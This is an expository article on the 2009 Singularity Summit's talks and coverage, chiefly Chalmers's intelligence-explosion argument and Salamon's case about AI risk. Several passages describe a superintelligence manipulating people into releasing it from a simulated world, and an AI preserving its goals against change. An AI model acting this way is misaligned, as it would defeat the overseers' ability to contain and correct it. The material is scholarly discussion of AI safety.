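# The 2009 Singularity Summit in New York: Talks and Press Coverage

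## What was the 2009 Singularity Summit, and who spoke there?

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference about artificial intelligence and the long-term future of technology. Its fourth meeting, on 3 and 4 October 2009, was the first on the East Coast of the United States. It took place in Kaufmann Hall at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. There were 26 speakers, not counting people who only sat on panels. The best known were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the software developer Stephen Wolfram and the investor Peter Thiel.

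The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute), a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organised the summit. In its press release for the event, the Institute described its purpose as studying the benefits and risks of advanced technologies (Singularity Institute, 2009). Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, described it more narrowly in *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* as working out how to build machines that are far more intelligent than people but still friendly to them.

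### The vocabulary of the talks

A *singularity*, in the sense common to most of the speakers, is a period of very fast change that begins when machines become more intelligent than people. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the name from black holes. He thought people today cannot describe a world remade by such machines, just as an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) expected humans to "create (or become)" creatures that surpass them in every intellectual respect. Kurzweil's version depends on humans becoming such creatures. Stuart Fox of Popular Science, one of the reporters excerpted in Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, considered the merging of humans with computers one of its two axioms.

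The Institute's own researchers spoke more of an *intelligence explosion*, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and so on. The argument doesn't depend on any particular rate of progress in computer chips. Anna Salamon of the Institute made this point to the audience, according to *Singularity Summit* (Jata, 2009), a discussion thread where attendees pooled their live notes.

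Speakers disagreed about whether *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) or *whole brain emulation* would come first. AGI means a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, whereas the programs of 2009 each did one narrow job. At the Summit, it usually meant a machine that engineers design from scratch. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working copy on a computer, without necessarily understanding how the original thinks. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said such a scan needs a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, and Jata noted that existing machines could already scan more finely. The largest brain simulation Sandberg cited had 22 million neurons, and a human brain has roughly four thousand times as many.

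*Uploading* means moving a particular person's mind to a computer. Emulation is one way to do it, but the proposed scanning method slices up the brain, so the original does not survive. Randal Koene, a neuroengineer, suggested replacing the brain piece by piece to keep a sense of continuity. Koene also argued that uploading was worth more than longer life alone, since a person who never aged could still die in an accident and would still depend on scarce resources.

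### From Stanford to New York

The Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the conference at Stanford University in 2006, and it stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2008, according to MIRI's page *Singularity Summit*. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, said in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that moving to New York would open the event to the East Coast and Europe. To some extent it did. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, mentions two London hedge fund managers who flew in for the weekend because they thought the singularity vital to long-term investing.

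Myers put the audience at more than 800 people and Reason at about 900. Even the lower figure is a third more than the roughly 600 people Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported at the second Summit. A full-price weekend ticket cost $498, but many people probably paid less. *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), a notice on the rationality forum Less Wrong, advertised discounts for students, for bloggers who mentioned the event and for anyone who registered before 20 August.

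### Two days of talks

An attendee's copy of the timetable, in *Conference sessions* (2009), lists 32 items, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. Later sections cover several of the main talks: Chalmers on the logic of the intelligence explosion, Salamon and Eliezer Yudkowsky on its dangers, Robin Hanson on experts, Thiel on economic growth, and Kurzweil on exponential trends.

Four speakers discussed how to build or define an intelligent machine. Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, argued that the pieces of AGI already existed. Marcus Hutter presented AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent weighs every computable pattern consistent with its data and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal whose blogger Ari Schulman covered the talks live, reported Hutter's argument that if AIXI is optimal,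 intelligence has an upper bound, which could lie below what a singularity requires.

Juergen Schmidhuber spoke about curiosity. In his theory, an agent finds something interesting when it is learning to compress it, that is, to describe the same data more briefly. He thought this explained science, art and jokes. One worry is that a machine given this goal might get far more compression from arranging to receive encrypted strings of zeros, and then the key, than from doing science. Schmidhuber has kept working on the idea, and *Position*, a 2026 conference poster by Schmidhuber and Herrmann, defines interestingness as expected future compression progress.

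Ben Goertzel wanted to combine several kinds of memory and learning in one system, and gave a demonstration with a virtual dog in the online world Second Life. He had given a 2006 talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and his talk at the 2007 Summit had "Nine Years" in its title. According to The New Atlantis, he told the New York audience that seven years were left. He thus kept to the same date, 2016, always on condition that people really tried.

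Talks about the brain took up about as much time as talks about machines. Ed Boyden of MIT described using light to switch on chosen groups of neurons, and said that most treatments for brain disorders could also enhance healthy people. When a questioner asked what would happen if tyrants got such enhancements first, Boyden answered that the brain is an integrated system in which improving one thing improves everything, which The New Atlantis found evasive. The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff presented a "conscious pilot" model, which ties consciousness to neurons firing in synchrony. He is also known for the view that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain. The New Atlantis reported that Kurzweil, closing the first day, said he doubted that brain processes involve quantum phenomena at all.

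Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, called the mind a kluge, a clumsy assembly of parts. Evolution gave people superb vision but a poor system for recalling memories, and Marcus thought engineers could do better. William Dickens of Northeastern University asked why IQ scores had risen so much over six decades when individual gains from schooling tend to fade by adulthood, and he attributed most of the rise to the environment. The science blogger Razib Khan, who took notes on nearly every talk, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* that Dickens also mentioned unpublished data with a correlation of 0.70 between economic growth and the rise in scores. The number is hard to use without a method or sample.

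The physicist Michael Nielsen explained what quantum computers can and cannot do, and on Sunday he gave a second talk on scientists collaborating online. The chemist Ned Seeman, who builds nanometre-scale structures out of DNA, also spoke. Wolfram appeared in conversation with Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, though Khan found that Wolfram did most of the talking. Wolfram thought people could search the set of all possible programs for useful ones, and he expected this search to produce artificial intelligence. He was not worried that the AI would kill anyone, because its purpose would be to find knowledge.

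Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, gave the most purely philosophical talk, and a reader's *Transcript* preserves nearly all of it. Drescher argued that people have a choice about some things their actions cannot cause. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. The contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes seems to gain you a thousand dollars whatever the predictor did. But people who take only the opaque box leave with the million, and Drescher sided with them.

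He then applied the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get $99 each, and two who both defect get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does. But Drescher said that two competent reasoners facing the same problem should expect to reach the same answer, so each does far better by cooperating, even though neither influences the other. He admitted that the argument assumes both players are perfectly rational and know this about each other, and that he had no satisfactory way to extend it to ordinary people. The New Atlantis described the talk as barely relevant to the singularity. Drescher linked the two by saying that a rational basis for kindness would help people decide what values to give an AI.

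A few talks had little to do with machine minds. Aubrey de Grey, who works on the biology of ageing, argued that therapies might one day improve faster than people age, so that death from old age would be continually postponed. He called this the "Methuselarity" and tried to provoke the audience by ranking it above the singularity. Benford spoke again on Sunday, about his company's attempt to derive longevity supplements from long-lived fruit flies. Gary Wolf of Wired talked about people who experiment on themselves, and Bela Nagy of the Santa Fe Institute compared methods of forecasting technology. Brad Templeton, chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued for self-driving cars, partly because human drivers killed 40,000 people a year in the United States. Myers reported that an insurance agent in the audience asked what would happen to collision insurance.

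### Was 2009 a turn to philosophy, economics and rationality?

The Less Wrong notice listed Hanson, Drescher and Chalmers as speakers of note to rationalists and described the organisers as trying to "raise the intellectual level this year". This could suggest that the Summit had moved from engineering towards philosophy, economics and the study of human judgement. MIRI also lists the programmes of the two previous years, which allow a rough check. The table sorts some of the talks by title, so it misses any topics the titles don't indicate.

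| Subject | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and ethics | Yudkowsky, Wallach, Harper, Hughes | none | Chalmers, Drescher |
| Economics and investment | Thiel | Brain (robots and unemployment) | Thiel, venture capital panel |
| Human judgement | none | none | Hanson, Yudkowsky, Marcus |
| The brain | none | Modha (brain emulation) | Sandberg, Koene, Hameroff, Boyden |
| Physics and chemistry | none | Gershenfeld (new kinds of computing) | Nielsen, Seeman, Wolfram |

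The claim looks good when 2009 is compared with 2008, but much weaker when it is compared with 2007. The 2008 speakers included Intel's chief technology officer, an IBM researcher and the founder of the X Prize, and no talk had a plainly philosophical title. In 2007, Thiel had already spoken about financial markets and the singularity. Stephen Omohundro's talk that year, published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), started from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. James Hughes discussed how alien a machine's mind would be and, in the text at IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, compared it with the failure to establish any rapport with a pet gecko.

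The main additions in 2009 were talks on human judgement and the brain, along with some physics. Judgement would have had a larger share if Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of expert forecasts, had spoken. The July announcements listed him, but the final timetable did not. Vassar's July summary fits the programme better than the Less Wrong notice does. He promised consciousness, life extension, quantum computing, brain-machine interfaces, forecasting and the future of scientific method, and did not mention economics. The programme also grew from 15 recorded items in 2008 to 31 in 2009, so there was room for more talks on most subjects.

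### Recordings, transcripts and notes

Most of the videos were online by 10 November 2009, according to The New Atlantis. MIRI still lists 31 audio recordings for the year, covering every item on the timetable except Seeman's talk. It offers only five transcripts: Vassar's introduction, both of Salamon's talks, Yudkowsky's talk, and the panel of Thiel, Yudkowsky and de Grey. Other transcripts exist or once did. A volunteer commenting on *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* reported finishing six more by January 2012, including Chalmers's, and Drescher's is a seventh.

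For the remaining talks, the available sources are the audio and incomplete notes written at the time. Khan missed Nagy's 8 a.m. talk after four hours' sleep, and Schulman skipped it too. The summit didn't always follow its timetable, which lists Drescher before Chalmers, although the live posts show that Chalmers went first. The timetable also lists a formal lecture by Kurzweil on Saturday evening, but The New Atlantis reported that he said he was just responding to the day's other speakers.

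Bryan Bishop took the fullest live notes, which are in Jata's thread. He typed very fast and almost word for word, and some of his slips change the meaning. In his notes, Salamon says AIXI "can be run by computers", which is false, since no computer could check every possible pattern. She very likely said "can't". Her third claim appears twice, first that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would" kill everyone and later that it "could". Readers can check the recording to see which she meant.

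## What did David Chalmers argue about the intelligence explosion?

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk on the first day titled "Simulation and the Singularity". He restated Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see what they had to deny. The blogger Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, named him the star speaker of the day. The talk grew into a journal article, *The Singularity*, in which Chalmers (2010) credits the Summit's invitation with spurring him to think harder about the subject. The article is longer and more careful than the talk, and it changes the argument in a few places.

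### From AI to AI++

The argument needs three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. It then runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
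4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" meant within years on the Summit slides. Chalmers relaxed this to decades in the article, although he still thought years a reasonable guess. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a general lack of interest.

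Chalmers gave later versions of the talk elsewhere, and at the City University of New York a philosopher in the audience objected that if anything can count as a defeater, the argument amounts only to the claim that there will be AI++ unless there isn't. Chalmers defined defeaters more narrowly in the article. If neither humans nor machines were able to build anything much more intelligent than a person, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong. Still, the objection shows how little the conclusion predicts. The conclusion is that the capacity to make AI++ will exist, and Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to use it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

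Chalmers gave two arguments that AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and the emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Both drew replies when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gave two issues to commentaries on the article. Awret (2012), the guest editor, surveys the commentaries in *Introduction* and reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational. Chalmers had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that if the brain relies on some exotic physical process, engineers could build machines that rely on it too, since nothing in his argument requires an ordinary computer.

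A subtler problem with the evolutionary argument is that our own existence tells us little about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Any creature that wonders about the odds must live somewhere that intelligence did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem by looking at traits that evolved several times independently on Earth, and concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like ours.

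### Which methods can keep improving?

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it and the improved versions yield more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible because, as Chalmers pointed out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

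Wood recorded four routes to AI from Chalmers's talk. Direct programming was "really hard" and learning was "still hard". Brain emulation was "not extendible", because a better emulation is just a more faithful copy of the same brain. Simulated evolution, in which programs vary and compete over many generations, was "where my money is". Evolution had already produced intelligence once, and a computer could run it in a faster and better environment than nature's.

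Chalmers disagreed about emulation with Kurzweil, whose forecasts of human-level AI rest on emulating the brain. Chalmers wrote that most neuroscientists seemed to find such forecasts overoptimistic. He thought emulations could still help indirectly, because copies of human researchers running on fast hardware might find an extendible method much sooner than the originals would. Enhancing living brains might also start an explosion, but he expected biology to limit how far it could go.

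In the article, Chalmers also dropped the bet on evolution. He doubted that direct programming would succeed and ruled out none of the other routes. According to Awret's summary, the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that none of programming, learning or evolution is sure to be extendible, and that hardware breakthroughs are too discontinuous and unpredictable to count on. This is a gap in Chalmers's argument. People have improved almost every program they have written, which is a good reason to expect some improvement in an AI, but not a large or quick one.

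### Does a better designer make a better designer?

Most of the difficulty lies in the step from AI+ to AI++. Good's reasoning gives an endless series of improvements, but these can add up to very little. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it, its successor is 5% more intelligent than that, the next 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. After three generations, intelligence stands at 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025, or about 1.18 times the human level. All later generations together raise it only to about 1.21, which is far short of AI++, even though every machine is more intelligent than its maker.

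If the gain stayed at 10%, the 49th generation would pass 100 times the human level, Chalmers's example of what AI++ might require. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the gain in each generation were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, but reaching 100 times the human level would take about 60 billion billion generations.

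Chalmers raises the halving case himself and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. To rule them out, he needs a *proportionality thesis*, which states that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The halving case violates this thesis at the first step. The first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, but the best machine it can design (1.155) is only 5% better than the best they could (1.10).

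If the thesis is true, the explosion follows by induction. Suppose the most intelligent machine people can design is *d* times as intelligent as they are, where *d* is more than 1. By the thesis, that machine can design a successor at least *d* times as intelligent as any machine people can design. Since the first machine is the most intelligent one people can design, its successor is at least *d* times as intelligent as it is. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least *d* to the power *n*.

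Chalmers supported the thesis because he thought that gains of 10% would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain larger. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person, with only relatively slightly less ability, designs nothing of importance. The example gives the thesis less support than it seems to. It shows that a small advantage can matter enormously for one invention, but the thesis is about designing better designers, which Turing did not do.

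Chalmers is more convincing when he argues that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. He adds that even if intelligence levelled off, machines slightly more intelligent than people but far faster would have some of the same effects. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher in Awret's survey, argued that building a machine that designs as well as its own designers is much harder than Chalmers imagined, and that people will not manage it in the foreseeable future.

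Several people at the City University talk objected that intelligence is too unclear a notion for this kind of argument, which measures it in percentages. Chalmers partly agrees, because for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitive judgements.

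Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires a capacity, G, such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability is one candidate. The argument also requires a second capacity, H, such as some kind of reasoning, that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. If G explodes, so will H. This version is clearer because people can debate one ability at a time. Chalmers considers the argument more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. But defining G does not show that any capacity fits the definition, and it is only a plausible guess that programming ability does.

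### A world with no way in

Simulated evolution also appealed to Chalmers because it could happen inside a closed virtual world. Salamon had opened the day with the dangers of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and Chalmers suggested a *leakproof singularity* as a way to control one. Wood noted four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, give no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets a person out of the simulation. On external input, Chalmers said that "the key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". A superintelligence that knew how people think could work out what would persuade them to release it, such as a promise to cure diseases.

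He didn't think anyone could seal such a world completely. As soon as people observe a simulation, information leaks out and affects them, and a simulation that nobody can observe is pointless. One of Wood's readers, Darren Reynolds, remembered this as pretty much the point of the talk.

Another reader, Martin Budden, agreed that evolution was the way to AI but disagreed with nearly everything else. He found it repugnant to cage an intelligence and arrogant to think that people could build a cage for minds better than their own. He also thought it would backfire, because an AI that grew up with no human contact might be too alien to talk to and would probably see people as its jailers. One that grew up among people might see them as rather dim parents. Wood replied that people will feel uneasy about constraining intelligent programs however they build them. He said Budden was probably right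 about whether a simulation could be leakproof.

The strongest objection to the rule about input came in a later comment by gwern, who argued that a virtual world complex enough to grow an AI would need constant data and maintenance from outside. gwern also pointed out that ordinary software has often detected that it is running inside a simulated computer.

By 2010 Chalmers had given up on confining AI++, saying it would be almost certainly impossible if the system wanted to escape. Even with no messages from outside, it might infer things about its designers from quirks in its world. He still recommended virtual worlds for early AI and AI+, because people could study these systems for a while without giving them control over anything. One version has a simple simulated physics and runs the minds separately from it. The inhabitants would look inside their heads, find no brains, and probably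 conclude that mind and matter are different substances. They would also find it hard to improve themselves, which Chalmers thought might not be bad at that stage.

The critic at City University wondered why people could not simply unplug a dangerous simulation. Chalmers answers in the article that if the inhabitants are conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide. He suggests leaving them isolated and slowing the simulation's clock.

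How much this matters depends partly on a dispute in moral philosophy. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, while Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Awret places Schmidhuber's *Gödel machines*, programs that can rewrite their own goals, on Kant's side of the dispute, but adds that they might still decide to rid the planet of biological life.

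### Would an uploaded person survive?

Chalmers sees four possible futures for people if AI++ arrives: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration, which means becoming superintelligent too. He prefers integration, which he expects would require uploading in the long run because brains are slow.

An upload would be of little use to you if it had no experiences. Chalmers argued that it would have them, mainly by imagining a brain whose neurons are replaced one at a time with computer parts that do exactly the same job. The person never behaves differently and still says they are conscious. If consciousness vanished all at once, one tiny part must have made the difference, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, people with half their experience missing would sincerely report that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it much more plausible that consciousness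 stays throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does, which is part of what Greenfield disputes.

Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be *you*, since a perfect twin would also be conscious but would still be someone else. Chalmers discusses three theories of personal identity. On biological theories, you survive only if your brain or body does. On psychological theories, you survive if your memories and other mental states carry on in the right way. On closest-continuer theories, you are whichever later being is most closely related to you. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one.

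Chalmers then gives two arguments for opposite conclusions. In the first, a machine scans Dave and creates a digital copy, DigiDave, without harming the original. We would naturally say that the man who walks away is Dave and that DigiDave is not. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn DigiDave into Dave. A scan that destroys the brain would then kill the person scanned. A closest-continuer theorist can reject this reasoning, but only by accepting that whether you survive depends on what happens to somebody else.

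Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that any one of these operations kills him. If none does, the wholly artificial person at the end is Dave. The surgeons could also do this over hours or minutes, and it is hard to say at what speed it would become fatal.

Chalmers leaned towards optimism about uploading but said he would hesitate before any procedure that destroyed his brain all at once. He was reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but less sure that there is always a fact about whether someone has survived. On what he calls the further-fact view, you could know everything physical and mental about Dave and DigiDave and still not know whether Dave had survived. On the deflationary view, there is nothing more to know, and nobody survives in the deep sense people imagine, even from one day to the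 next, so uploading is not much worse than going to sleep and waking up. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, one of the commentators, found that thought liberating.

The talk also covered *reconstructive uploading*, in which a superintelligence uses brain scans, recordings, writings and other people's memories to rebuild someone who has died. If identical twins had identical scans, a reconstruction of one would be just as good a reconstruction of the other, so it seems arbitrary to say which of them has come back. Chalmers planned to get himself reconstructed by writing about the singularity, in the hope that somebody would bring him back to prove him wrong.

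### Learning, and the speed of AI research

Chalmers bet in New York that AI would come from simulated evolution, but so far the leading systems have come from machine learning. Engineers train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, then train them further by rewarding good answers. The use of machine learning doesn't weaken the step from AI to AI+, because the method has proved extendible. Engineers have repeatedly improved the algorithms and extended the training. But it is a serious problem for the leakproof singularity. Chalmers warned that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model human psychology, and today's systems learn from human texts first.

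Chalmers noted that an intelligence explosion could start from AI below human level, provided that it could build a better successor. There is also some evidence now on whether AI speeds up AI development. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved.

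The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) includes some figures from that document. AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

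The laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The Taiwanese reporter 羅 (2026) writes in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* that the interview was with the Financial Times, and that Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to faster releases and said human oversight would not disappear entirely.

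Both accounts can be true. AI could do much useful work on its successors without shortening the whole process much, if people remain the slowest part. The October finding deserves more weight on the question of speed because it came from an assessment of speed, while the reports of the interview include no measurement. Google also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which might explain faster releases just as well.

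Programming is the obvious candidate for Chalmers's G. At this one company, AI's share of programming grew very quickly without a matching increase in the speed of AI research, which counts somewhat against the proportionality thesis. But the thesis is about what machines can design by themselves, and they still needed help with 88% of the code changes.

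## What did the speakers say about AI risk, human judgement and economic growth?

Chalmers asked whether machines would become far more intelligent than people. Anna Salamon, who had opened the Summit a few hours earlier, spoke more about what such machines would do. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she claimed that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save us. Bryan Bishop's live notes record her reasoning, but they have gaps.

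Salamon looked for features that almost any very intelligent machine would share. She admitted that nobody knows what kind of AI people will build, or when, and said that talking about minds that aren't human is like talking about animals that aren't starfish. But some things are useful for so many purposes that they keep turning up. Digital codes, for example, appear in DNA, writing and computer memory.

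### What would a superintelligence want with people?

She first claims that intelligence is like Archimedes's lever. An agent with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a more intelligent agent finds better arrangements and more ways to reach them. This is how people went from stone tools to Starbucks. A machine that controlled only the pixels on a screen could still persuade people to do physical work for it, and eventually to build machinery that made their help unnecessary.

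Salamon also thought there was plenty of room above human intelligence. Evolution increased intelligence slowly and blindly until, perhaps 100,000 years ago, people could sustain a culture, and culture took over from there. If people started building civilisation almost as soon as they could, they are probably near the minimum for general intelligence. This is a good argument that more intelligent machines are possible. It is a weaker guide to how much they could do, because much human progress came from slow trial and error, and a faster thinker would still have to wait for experimental results.

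The second claim rests on the differences between how a person and a digital mind could develop. Raising and educating a person takes about 20 years and often produces unexpected results. Engineers could copy a digital mind, change the copy, test it within minutes and keep the version that was best at mathematics or earning money. There would be few copies if the first AI cost a million dollars a day to run, but there could soon be billions if it ran on an ordinary computer. Some of those copies could do AI research or earn the money to pay for it. A very fast change is therefore possible, but its likelihood depends on the cost of running the first AI, which Salamon left open.

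The third claim follows from the first if matter, energy and space are limited. A superintelligence can probably get more of whatever it wants by using the atoms in and around us for something else, even if it doesn't hate anyone. Most ways of rearranging a person's body or surroundings kill the person, so people survive only if the machine's goals require it.

Some people hope that AI would keep humans as trading partners. In economic theory, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Salamon replied that an AI that wanted trading partners could design better ones. An Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s, is still useful, but its metal and desk space could be put to better use.

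Her reply works because the theory compares trading with not trading, but a powerful machine could also take what the other party has. People often trade instead of stealing because victims resist and courts punish thieves. The hope therefore depends on whether people could still deter the machine from stealing, and they probably couldn't if Salamon's first two claims are right.

Others hope that AI would ignore us, as we ignore ants. Salamon pointed out that people have left less and less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. A third hope is that the machines would at least carry on human culture, but she expected them to scrap it, as a programmer scraps obsolete code. Fruit tastes good to us and dung tastes good to dung beetles because of receptors that a designer could set either way. She thought that curiosity, play and love also depend on how a mind is designed, and that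 a mind built without them would not acquire them just by being intelligent. This puts her on the side of Hume, who argued that reason alone does not lead to morality.

The argument's weak point is that it is about *most* possible goals, and engineers don't pick goals at random. They try to build something people will want to use. Salamon allowed for this by excepting machines specifically designed to be safe. People still disagree about how exact the design has to be, and whether ordinary engineering, which fixes faults as they appear, would get close enough.

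Salamon thought nobody could steer an intelligence explosion that had already started. Her fourth claim was that people could choose beforehand what kind of AI to start with. They would only need to design one mind they could predict, not predict every possible mind. This wouldn't require confining the AI, as Chalmers's closed simulation would, because the AI would want what its designers wanted. It would also want to keep those goals, just as a person who doesn't want people to die would refuse a pill that would make them want to kill. An AI with bad goals would protect its goals too, so people have to get the design right the first time.

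Old stories about sorcerers warn of wishes that go wrong, and an AI might leave people permanently stuck in a pleasant state. Salamon answered that if you would regret such a future, an AI with your values wouldn't bring it about. That is true, but giving an AI your values is difficult. She suggested starting with research on moral psychology, prediction and decision-making. Her fourth claim needed the most explaining, but Khan found the end of the talk hurried and thought the audience might have missed some points.

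*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, gave in London four weeks after the Summit. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, but no one would have a practical theory of how to make it friendly.

### Detailed stories and unfamiliar dangers

Late on the second day, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Institute, tried to explain why people pay so little attention to risks of this size. His talk, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", covered some of the same experiments as a book chapter he had drafted three years earlier. One of the talk's main subjects was the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

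Wood recorded the example, a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman randomly divided 115 professional analysts into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's estimate was 1% and the second's was 4%. But the second scenario is only one of the ways a suspension could happen, so it can't be more probable than a suspension for any reason.

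Ari Schulman, reporting for The New Atlantis (2009), called the fallacy a ridiculous example. He argued that plausible doesn't mean probable, and that people are being rational when hearing a reason for an event makes them more likely to believe it happened.

The experiment partly answers him, since the analysts estimated probability, not plausibility. But each analyst saw only one statement, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked. Even so, at least one group was wrong. If Poland made a break as likely as the second group thought, the first group's estimate was much too low. That possibility is more worrying for Yudkowsky's subject, because people who think about extinction usually have, like the first group, a vague danger in mind and no story to go with it.

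Another experiment is harder to explain in Schulman's way. Yudkowsky (2006) describes it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll the die 20 times, and each student would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen came up. The choices were RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR, and 65% of the students chose the second.

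The second sequence is the first with an extra green in front, so it can never come up without the first coming up too. Starting from any particular roll, the first has a 2 in 243 chance and the second 4 in 729, a third less. There were no causes or reasons to consider, and the students had money at stake. They seem to have chosen the sequence that looked most like the die, which is mostly green.

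The same mistake can make people feel too safe. The 2006 chapter warns about reassurances that depend on several things all going right. If a plan has seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 48% chance of working. If there are seven independent dangers and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening is 52%. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step will work and underestimate the chance that at least one danger will happen. Extinction is a risk of the second kind, since any one of several causes would be enough.

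Yudkowsky applied three other biases to extinction:

- **Availability** means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People think homicide kills more people than stomach cancer, although it kills fewer. Yudkowsky cites a study in which such errors closely followed how often newspapers reported each cause of death. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people probably underestimate the risk.
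- **Scope insensitivity** means that feelings don't grow with the size of a problem. A disaster that kills a million people does not feel a thousand times worse than one that kills a thousand, and the death of everyone may not feel much worse again.
- **The bystander effect** is the tendency of people in a crowd to be less likely to help someone in trouble. Everybody on Earth is a bystander to a threat of extinction, and each can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

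These explanations are more speculative than the experiments, because nobody can compare people's estimates of extinction risk with how often extinction happens. The biases may also work in opposite directions. People could underestimate the risk from AI because nobody remembers an AI destroying the world, or overestimate it because they have seen *The Terminator*.

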